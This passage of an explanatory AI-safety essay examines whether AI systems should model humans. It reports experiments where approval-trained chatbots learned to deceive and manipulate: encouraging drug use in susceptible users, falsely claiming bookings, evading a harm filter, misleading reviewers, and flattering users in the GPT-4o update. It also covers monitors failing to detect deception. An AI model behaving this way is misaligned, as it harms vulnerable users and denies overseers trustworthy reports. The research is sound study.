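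Developers can't avoid the problem by calling the simulated person an abstraction. Yudkowsky's essay *Nonperson Predicates* points out that an element marked "abstract" is still part of the computation, and that the whole may still be sentient. The essay proposes a test, the *nonperson predicate*, that returns 1 for every computation that is a person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else. Developers would run only the computations for which it returns 0, since these are guaranteed not to contain a person. Because the test is allowed to return 1 for computations that aren't people, in principle it doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. Yudkowsky suspects that in practice nobody can resolve only half of their confusion about consciousness.

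A predictor that has learned that flattering averages and frightening costs sway the board is very unlikely to be a person. The concern that a model of someone might itself have experiences grows as the model becomes more detailed. If the city simulated each of nine board members reading all 2,000 summaries, it would run 18,000 simulated readings overnight, and whether any of them involved experience would matter a great deal. Predicting a vote rarely requires that much detail. Lang and Forré's proposal that a model imitate the reviewers' understanding comes closer to such a simulation than an ordinary reward model does, but imitating how somebody reads a log file is still far from simulating the whole person.

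The remaining argument concerns unintended agents, which are parts of a system that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that people choose actions for their consequences, so predicting them can become a search over candidates that include goal-directed reasoners. For example, a good way to predict a chess player's next move is to look for strong moves, so a system trained only to predict may come to contain something that plays chess. Similarly, a model that predicts how the city's chief engineer will respond to a budget cut may come to contain something that plans ahead as the engineer does. If that planner's goals differed from those the developers intended, they would have built an extra agent without meaning to.

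A predictor can plan internally without having goals in the outside world, and the chess-playing part might only supply predictions. A simple predictor of yes-or-no votes has even less use for such a part. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think modelling human preferences makes unintended agents only slightly more likely.

### The requirements for a behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is meant to reduce several of these dangers together. The Arbital entry gives these aims for the version that may modify itself. The AI should avoid mind crime, both when it models humans and in its other internal processes. It should not manipulate its programmers, and it should find self-improvement somewhat harder. It should also not model distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, presumably because an AI that predicted a hostile and very clever mind in detail might start to respond to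 what that mind wanted.

Yudkowsky's list of what the builders might need is demanding:

- A nonperson predicate that can screen every hypothesis the AI might consider. It must have no loopholes, and it must let through enough harmless hypotheses for the AI to be able to think.
- A nonperson predicate that can do the same for every subprogram and every change the AI might make to itself, and that lets through enough of them to make up a complete AI.
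- A class of human models that are clearly not sapient, and a reliable way to tell every time the AI tries to model a human.
- A way to tell when the AI tries to model a distant civilisation, so that the builders can stop the attempt or remove the reason for it.
- A way to keep all these restrictions in place when the AI reflects on itself and changes its own code.

Alien civilisations may be easier to exclude. Nobody can see aliens, so Yudkowsky expects that leaving them out won't damage the rest of the AI's picture of the world. Humans are much harder to leave out because, in a city, they partly affect things such as passenger numbers, land prices and where streets bend. A detector that reacted to all of these would constantly interrupt the transit generator, while one that ignored them might miss a model of the board that the generator had built from planning records.

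The version that doesn't improve itself needs fewer mechanisms, because its builders can leave the manipulation of programmers off the list of subjects it is approved to model. Yudkowsky thinks this might be most of what is needed, provided the AI never models anything outside that list, even in ways that nobody designed or noticed.

According to the entry, even if an AI did not model its programmers in detail, its builders would still have to solve most of the other problems of making an AI that carries out limited commands and accepts correction. Yudkowsky hopes those problems would then be significantly easier.

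### Where overseers can draw a line

Kumar and Garrabrant place modelling people close to manipulating them because a system with a good psychological model can work out what mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would react to what it does. Suppose the city has a predictor of the board's approval. In an afternoon, a programmer could turn it into a system for persuading the board by adding a loop that writes fifty summaries of each network and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval.

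But some human models are further from manipulation than this. For example, a similar loop around a ridership forecast produces better timetables. The danger is greatest when the model represents how people judge proposals and the system's output goes to those same people. A small difference between two designs also doesn't mean that one often turns into the other by accident, because a bug is less likely than a programmer to add a working loop of this kind.

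*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of a February 2021 conversation between Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant still thought that a system that models humans might slip into manipulating them, but was now more worried that overseers who inspected its internal workings could not tell modelling from manipulation. Garrabrant now considered this the strongest reason for keeping human models out, although the 2019 text had not included it.

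Suppose overseers can partly read what a generator is computing. If its task is to calculate the soil pressure around a tunnel and they find a representation of the board's chairwoman, something is wrong and they can stop it. If it also has to predict her vote, they will find such a representation all the time, because the generator needs to represent what she will notice whether it is writing a clear summary or a misleading one. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of serious work might enable people to distinguish very advanced thinking about physics from thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing honest modelling of humans from manipulative modelling, so the practical conclusion is to forbid both kinds.

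Overseers would still need a way to detect traces of humans in a system. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant compared this task to checking a credit-scoring system for racial bias by testing whether anyone can recover an applicant's race from the system's last layer. A similar test for traces of humans would have to work much better. Garrabrant suggested that the right measure would resemble mutual information, but that nobody had yet invented the exact concept.

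A member of the audience questioned where to draw the line, since an AI that knows nothing about humans could still reason about agents in general, conclude that something was running its sandbox, and attack it. Garrabrant and Shah both thought that reasoning about agents should probably be forbidden too, but Garrabrant didn't know whether a very powerful system could do without it. If every such system ends up thinking about agents, there may be no useful work that the restriction allows.

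Oversight can also introduce human models. Shah distinguished feedback on results from *process-level feedback*, in which people judge how the system reached them. People can reward a correct physics answer without revealing much about themselves. When they judge the reasoning, their feedback contains information about how they think, which the system may learn. Shah guessed, using a number he made up on the spot, that process-level feedback might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold. In a sales system it might add 1%, because selling already requires so much knowledge of people. Shah said this point had weakened his earlier claim that the task mattered far more than the source of the feedback.

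Developers who avoid process-level feedback have to let the system find its own way of reasoning, by something like evolution. That reasoning may be alien and hard to understand, and Garrabrant acknowledged that unintended agents are a bigger problem on this path. Keeping models of humans out to avoid one source of such agents could therefore create another. Overseers could reduce this conflict by watching the system's reasoning and stopping the system if it starts to model people, without training it on their opinion of how it thinks. Garrabrant claimed that the dangers of the two paths were different enough for researchers to study both, but did not claim to know which path was riskier.

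Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. He replied that the system would learn some information about humans, but that oversight would be good enough to keep it from manipulating them. Developers could train it on cases designed to provoke bad behaviour, examine the concepts it has learned for signs of deception, and test what it would have done in other circumstances. He also expected systems without human models to be much less useful, and judged the path that relies on human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work. Even so, he favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

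Garrabrant and Shah agreed that much of their disagreement depended on how well people will be able to oversee such systems, but neither offered an experiment that would settle it. If overseers can learn to recognise a misleading summary by examining the computation that produced it, Garrabrant loses most of his reason for strictly excluding models of humans. If they can't, Shah's approach depends on methods that fail when a system has learned to manage its overseers.

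### Ignorance as a safeguard

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault example, left a sceptical comment under Yudkowsky's Arbital entry. He doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He considered such a failure a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble one way or another.

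A generator that would mislead the board if it understood the board is already flawed, and withholding the information doesn't fix the flaw. It may even hide the flaw, because the developers never see the behaviour that would have alerted them. This is a serious objection to relying on ignorance alone. Shah made a related point about very capable systems in Bensinger's transcript. A science AI only somewhat smarter than humans might be safer for knowing little about them, but a much more capable one with its own goals might seek more resources, study the world to get them, and quickly learn about people. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever.

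Keeping models of humans out of an AI system could still be useful as a temporary second safeguard, since a hidden fault does less damage in a system that can't predict its reviewers.

Modeling people can also cause trouble without a coding error or a hostile goal, because ordinary training can produce a human simulator like the SmartVault reporter. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers keeping facts about humans, or details of the training process, from the model. That would make people's answers harder to predict and might make honest answers easier to learn by comparison. The protection lasts only while the model can't work out the missing facts from everything else it has learned.

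## Experiments on approval training and persuasion

Researchers have trained generators to win people's approval and have used predictors of people's responses to choose persuasive messages. The earliest of these experiments used models that were small even by 2024 standards.

### Training on users' ratings

Chatbot companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free, so training on them is tempting. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Language models simulated the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then ran another round with the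 new version.

The simulated users had weaknesses that the chatbot could exploit. Some told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings if it encouraged them. Others asked a booking assistant for a ticket. Its booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see, and they tended to give low ratings if the assistant mentioned it. Another group asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterward. The rest asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

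Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. In therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use, violence and theft. In political conversations, it agreed strongly with extreme views. When people were considering something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. The booking assistant claimed to have booked the ticket, or tried to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking if they were sure about New York in such weather. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training.

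Williams and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background notes in the prompt implied that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The independent users gave good ratings to good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned this even when the notes didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

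Training can teach a chatbot to target susceptible users even when they are a small minority, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others, while good advice gets one from 40% of susceptible users and 80% of the others. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets a thumbs-up 79.2% of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets one 11.6% of the time. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest good advice gets one 80.2% of the time. That gain of one percentage point is too small to make anyone watching the average rating suspicious, but training can still optimize for it.

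Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training data into each round, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when this made up 75% of the data. The added data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, even though its behaviour was not much safer. These tests were also poor at detecting harm, since the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as the original model.

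They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant adapted to the filter. It stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk people out of booking, which was harder to detect.

Experiments with simulated users can show that a model trained this way finds susceptible people if they exist and it can recognise them, but not how many such people there are or how real people would rate a chatbot that encouraged them to steal. Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly because the experiment could have harmed them. They also point out that paid reviewers are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about which reviewer will rate its answer. The transport board is more like the users in this respect, because it has the same few members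 each time and their habits change little from one network to the next.

### Reviewers who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two models of 7 billion parameters. One task was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for one of them. The other was to write a short program. Human reviewers judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

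For the stories, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them access to the story and three minutes per question. For the programs, they recruited ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The researchers already knew the correct answers, so they could count the reviewers' mistakes.

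Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the story task. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. There wasn't enough data on human judgements for the programming task. The researchers had noticed that reviewers usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

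| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted, before → after | Reviewers' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The first column of numbers gives q from the audit argument, the share of bad outputs that look good. Wen and colleagues measured it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If reviewers had accepted every correct answer, their approval would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.1 before training with the Chatbot Arena reward and 1.4 afterwards. The real figures would be lower, since reviewers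 surely rejected some correct answers.

The trained model invented better-sounding statistics and quotations than the original model did, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

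Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but Wen's probe did little better than guessing on the team's own model. This is a bad sign for Shah's hope that overseers could examine a model's concepts for deception, though the team tested only one method, on small models.

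But the training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, who had also worked on the experiments with simulated users, went through the code. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), but the model received at most about the first 480. In at least 86% of cases, this excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. When the three reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and to argue for it.

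They then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and prompted it to reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model barely beat random guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell during training. They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

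They lacked the time and computing budget to test everything, and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers. So nobody has shown that people would judge the corrected model's answers more accurately. Wen and colleagues defended the limits on what the reward model could see as a realistic picture of reviewers who can't check everything. But their paper didn't mention the limits and presented the setup as standard practice.

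The reviewers did accept more wrong answers, but the re-examination changes the likely explanation. A model that can't find the right answer, and is rewarded by a judge that can't check it, can improve only by sounding right. Once the model could read the story, answering correctly became the easier way to get a reward. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument depends in part on the condition that making a bad answer look good is easier than producing a good one. Developers who train a model to answer questions about a text can avoid that situation by supplying the text. A city can't supply ten years of experience with an unbuilt transit network, so its position may be closer to the flawed experiment than to the corrected one.

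### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally came close to running the first of these experiments on real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

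The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed the model's memory of users and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

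OpenAI reported that its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial measured whether users liked a model that OpenAI had partly trained to be liked by users, so it was not an independent audit, and a good result was no evidence against flattery. The testers were better able to judge this, since nobody had trained the model on their impressions. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good.

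This is the best evidence that approval training can go wrong in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about which part of the training was responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

Research since then has not settled how much sycophancy comes from approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a mixed record. In Anthropic's preference data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Some researchers have also found sycophancy in models before any approval training, though this finding didn't replicate on OpenAI's base models. Across eleven models, chatbots took the user's side in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side that was. A model doesn't need to know much about someone to be sycophantic. In one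 set of experiments, a plain statement of the user's opinion was enough, and whether the user claimed to be an expert made almost no difference.

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in preference data skews the reward and, in turn, changes the model's behaviour. The size of the change follows from the objective r − βd that OpenAI used for GPT-2. If d is the usual measure of drift, full training multiplies the model's original odds of agreeing with the user by exp(δ/β), where δ is the extra reward for agreeing.

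Suppose δ is 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reviewers then choose the agreeable answer only 55% of the time if the answers are otherwise equal. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time would then do so about 65% of the time. Real training usually stops before this point, but developers could easily overlook a 55% preference in their data.

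### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The board's approval predictor would become a persuasion system if it were used in a loop with *best-of-n selection*, in which a system generates n candidates and keeps the one that the predictor scores highest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested this method on political opinions.

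In three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. In a typical condition, average final agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up on one of the models, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

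To build the predictor, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's belief. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor picked one. They tested this selection separately from the other things that might make a model persuasive:

| Change | Compared with | Extra persuasion, in points |
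|---|---|---|
| Predictor picks the replies of two open Llama models | Same models, no selection | 2.32 |
| Predictor picks the replies of commercial models | Same models, no selection | 0.63 |
| Prompt to give facts and evidence | Prompt only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | No personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | Smaller models | 1.59 |
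| GPT-4o of March 2025 | GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Selection raised the effect of the smallest Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o without selection. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems. That is probably right, although their small model relied on a predictor built from a much larger one. The gain was smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not measurably change their persuasiveness.

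The large difference between the two versions of GPT-4o came from changes OpenAI made after initial training, and outsiders don't know what they were. The estimate for computing power comes from a line fitted through all the models. Among commercial models alone, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of size, because companies train them in different ways.

Persuasive models mostly gave people a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Prompts that told the model to use a technique from the psychology of persuasion, either appealing to the listener's moral values or deep canvassing (in which canvassers listen and exchange personal stories), were less effective than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

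The persuasion methods made the models' claims less accurate. Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Selection by the predictor lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models. The prompt for facts and evidence lowered it much more, from 78% to 62% in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In the most persuasive combination of methods, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

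The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. Persuasion seemed to depend on the number of claims, and a model that makes 22 of them in a nine-minute conversation gets some wrong, while the listener can't check them all in that time.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the claims. True, relevant claims are good reasons to change one's mind. But if the model persuades people by making more claims than anyone can check, many of them false, it exploits a weakness in how people judge. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the predictor only on how far people's opinions moved, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

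The participants were also paid, and people at home may have little patience for a long political argument with a chatbot. This objection has become weaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and that some of these conversations are about politics and can shift people's views. In the study, AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. The experts included the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, among them four world champions.

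Google DeepMind (2026) separates efficacy, which is how well a model's attempts at manipulation work, from propensity, which is how readily it makes them. Most persuasion experiments mix the two. The study randomly assigned people to an AI with explicit steering, an AI with less explicit steering, or a comparison without AI. Researchers measured attitudes beforehand, and both attitudes and behaviour afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade, so their results are about efficacy. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study acquired the propensity from the ratings, without being told to persuade.

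### Knowledge of people or the incentive

Kumar and Garrabrant want generators that know little about people. Their proposal depends on how such generators compare with ones that know more, and none of these experiments tested that, since every generator had already learned from large amounts of human writing. Williams and colleagues and Wen and colleagues instead changed what the model was rewarded for. In an additional run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers. It became more accurate, and when it was wrong it misled reviewers far less often than the model trained for approval.

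So a bad incentive can be enough to make a model mislead people when it has already learned a good deal about them. Whether a model that had learned less would also mislead them is still an open question, but the programming task gives some reason to think it might. Like GPT-2 when it learned to copy sentences, the model needed no psychology to exploit the students' habit of writing a few simple tests, because the reward already favoured programs that passed such tests.

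Hackenburg and colleagues kept the instruction to persuade while varying what models knew about individual listeners, but they did not vary knowledge of people in general. They gave models the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also age, gender and political allegiance. This information increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 points, and no method of using it added more than one point, apparently because the same facts work on most people.

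In the therapy experiment with 2% susceptible users, knowing which user it was talking to helped the chatbot far more. Encouragement won over the susceptible users and put off the others, so the chatbot could gain from it only if it could tell the two groups apart. Personal information is therefore most dangerous when people respond in opposite ways to the same message. A generator that sends one summary to the whole transport board would gain little from knowing each member, but if it wrote to the members separately, it could promise the chairwoman lower costs and a colleague more night trains.

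### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. In April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

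Manipulation has since returned as a risk to assess under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks in their most capable models: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, especially in large populations or among people who make important decisions.

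OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the code and a California law, accordingly includes harmful manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. According to OpenAI's announcement, the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting that framework too, after a model came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

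Google DeepMind (2025) went further and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect severe large-scale harm. This threshold is exploratory as well. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop more slowly than in some other areas and society could defend itself. Anthropic included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025.

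Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses a model to influence others, and OpenAI's examples also involve deliberate use. Hackenburg and colleagues' results bear directly on this risk. The GPT-4o update doesn't fit as well, because nobody was using the model to influence anyone. A generator that learns to get bad designs past its own reviewers fits better under other categories. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control includes models that can hide flaws in software well enough to survive expert review, and Google has a separate level for models that can get around basic oversight.

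Monitoring after release makes sense for influence operations, which leave traces in many accounts and conversations. It would have been a poor way to protect the 2% of users in the therapy experiment, unless reviewers knew which conversations to read.

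## Useful work without a model of humans

Every generator in these experiments learned from large amounts of human writing before it was rewarded for approval. Keeping human models out would require a different kind of system, which developers have little reason to build unless it can do something they need. Mathematics, engineering and natural science are the obvious places to look for such uses, because people's approval doesn't make an answer correct or a bridge stable.

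### STEM AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. One of them, STEM AI (after science, technology, engineering and mathematics), applies Kumar and Garrabrant's idea. Developers train a model in a sandbox, only on abstract problems in these subjects, and leave out everything that would teach it about people. They use transparency tools, which help them inspect what a neural network is computing, to make sure the model isn't modeling anything outside the sandbox. If this works, the model becomes very good at its subjects but remains bad at tricking people.

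Hubinger asks whether each proposal has *outer alignment*, meaning that the best possible performer on the training objective would be a system people want. STEM AI probably doesn't. The best possible solver of physics problems would benefit from more computers and from staying switched on, which could set it against people even though nobody trained it to oppose them. However, training may never produce such an extreme system. *Inner alignment* concerns what training does produce, and Hubinger hopes this would be easier to control without human models, partly because modelling people may produce unintended agents.

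The sandbox rule isn't enough to guarantee this. A model that reasons only about the sandbox could still create another model that reasons about things outside it. For example, engineers might ask it for a program that schedules tunnelling machines, and it might write one that learns from experience. If the city then connected that program to city records, it could start learning about the work crews and the transport board. Hubinger therefore suggests a further condition, that the model contain either no optimisation or only *myopic* optimisation, which aims only at the immediate answer and gives no weight to what happens later.

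Hubinger left open how expensive STEM AI would be to train, since that depends on how hard STEM subjects are for machine learning compared with language. He was more worried about whether the finished system would be useful enough, because it couldn't run a company or answer customers' questions. But if it produced cheap nanotechnology or cures for major diseases, those might be worth more than anything other kinds of AI could offer, and the income could pay for making more general systems safe.

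STEM AI could not do that safety work itself, because it is meant to be safe by never modeling humans, and making AI do what humans want requires modeling them. It is the only one of the eleven proposals with this defect. It might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building dangerous AI, without speeding up safety research. Hubinger says developers could use it on projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but he doubts that this would work very well.

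### Results that nobody has to approve

A generator can learn without human feedback if there is another way to distinguish good results from bad ones. In Bensinger's transcript, audience member Donald Hobson pointed out that existing methods for doing this work on problems that a computer with unlimited time could solve by brute force. Developers can write down an exact test of success, and the AI finds something that passes much faster than brute force would. Garrabrant thought a STEM AI might be built up from such skills, for example by learning to solve differential equations in general, but he didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner.

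In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, played against itself and learned to prefer moves that led to wins. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human experts' games. That network predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was a weaker player.

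So a generator can ignore people without losing anything, at least where a computer can simulate the whole problem perfectly. A Go program would still break the stricter rule that Garrabrant and Shah considered, which bans any reasoning about agents, because the program looks for its opponent's best reply.

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids by training on shapes that laboratories had already measured. A contest called CASP tests such systems every two years on proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). The score is the average of the four percentages. AlphaFold's median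 score in 2020 was 92.4.

When Garrabrant wondered whether AI could do superhuman scientific work without learning from humans how to do it, Shah cited AlphaFold as an example. Checking AlphaFold's predictions against unpublished measurements is close to an independent audit, since it couldn't have been fitted to the errors in those measurements.

A formal proof is easier to check than a protein because checking it requires no laboratory. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need 197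 days to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation between steps makes no difference. In the audit argument, q was the share of bad outputs that look good. For Lean, q is close to zero and stays there however much the generator knows about mathematicians. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted and that the proof assumes nothing extra, but this takes much less work than reading the proof. The checking software might also contain a bug that a generator trained on its verdicts could learn to exploit, so it is useful to check proofs separately with other software.

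The check replaced human approval, but Claude still had a model of humans because Anthropic had trained it on human text. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is therefore strong evidence that people with the right check can trust a result from a system that models humans, but it isn't evidence that a system without human models could have found the proof. Developers who wanted Claude's mathematical ability without its model of humans would have to remove that model after training or start again with very different data.

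One reader of Hubinger's proposal conjectured that valuable science requires a human perspective, so a STEM AI would either model humans or be bad at science. AlphaFold is a counterexample for a narrow task. The conjecture is open for broad research, since today's strongest general systems are language models, which learn from human writing.

A formal check also covers only what someone has stated formally. Engineers could ask for a proof that the stress in a tunnel lining stays below a limit, given a mathematical description of the soil. The proof wouldn't establish whether the description matches the real soil or whether people want the tunnel.

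### How much information about people a task requires

Shah's main argument against leaving human models out is that a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so k bits can pick out one option among 2^k. A capable system could do an enormous number of things, and people want very few of them. Picking out those few takes many bits, and most of these have to be about what people want. Shah concluded that the most useful systems will be the ones that obtain the most such information, interpret it correctly and act sensibly where they are still unsure, so a system that avoids the information will be less useful.

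Suppose a transit network involves twenty yes-or-no design choices, which makes 2^20, or about a million, possible networks. Soil, gradients and cost settle twelve of the choices. The other eight, such as whether night trains are worth higher fares and which of two streets should have the station, depend on the residents. If exactly one combination is right and all are equally likely beforehand, a generator with only engineering knowledge can narrow the million networks down to 256. It then has a 1 in 256 chance of choosing the right one, because it lacks the 8 bits that would settle the remaining choices.

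The transport board could supply them by voting on complete networks one at a time, but it would need about 128 votes on average to reach the right one. It could instead answer the eight questions. From those answers, the generator would learn what the residents want but almost nothing about how the board reads a summary. A long series of votes would reveal much more about that, including the board's weakness for a good average waiting time. Shah is right that the generator needs information about people, but a list of their wishes is of little use for getting a bad network approved.

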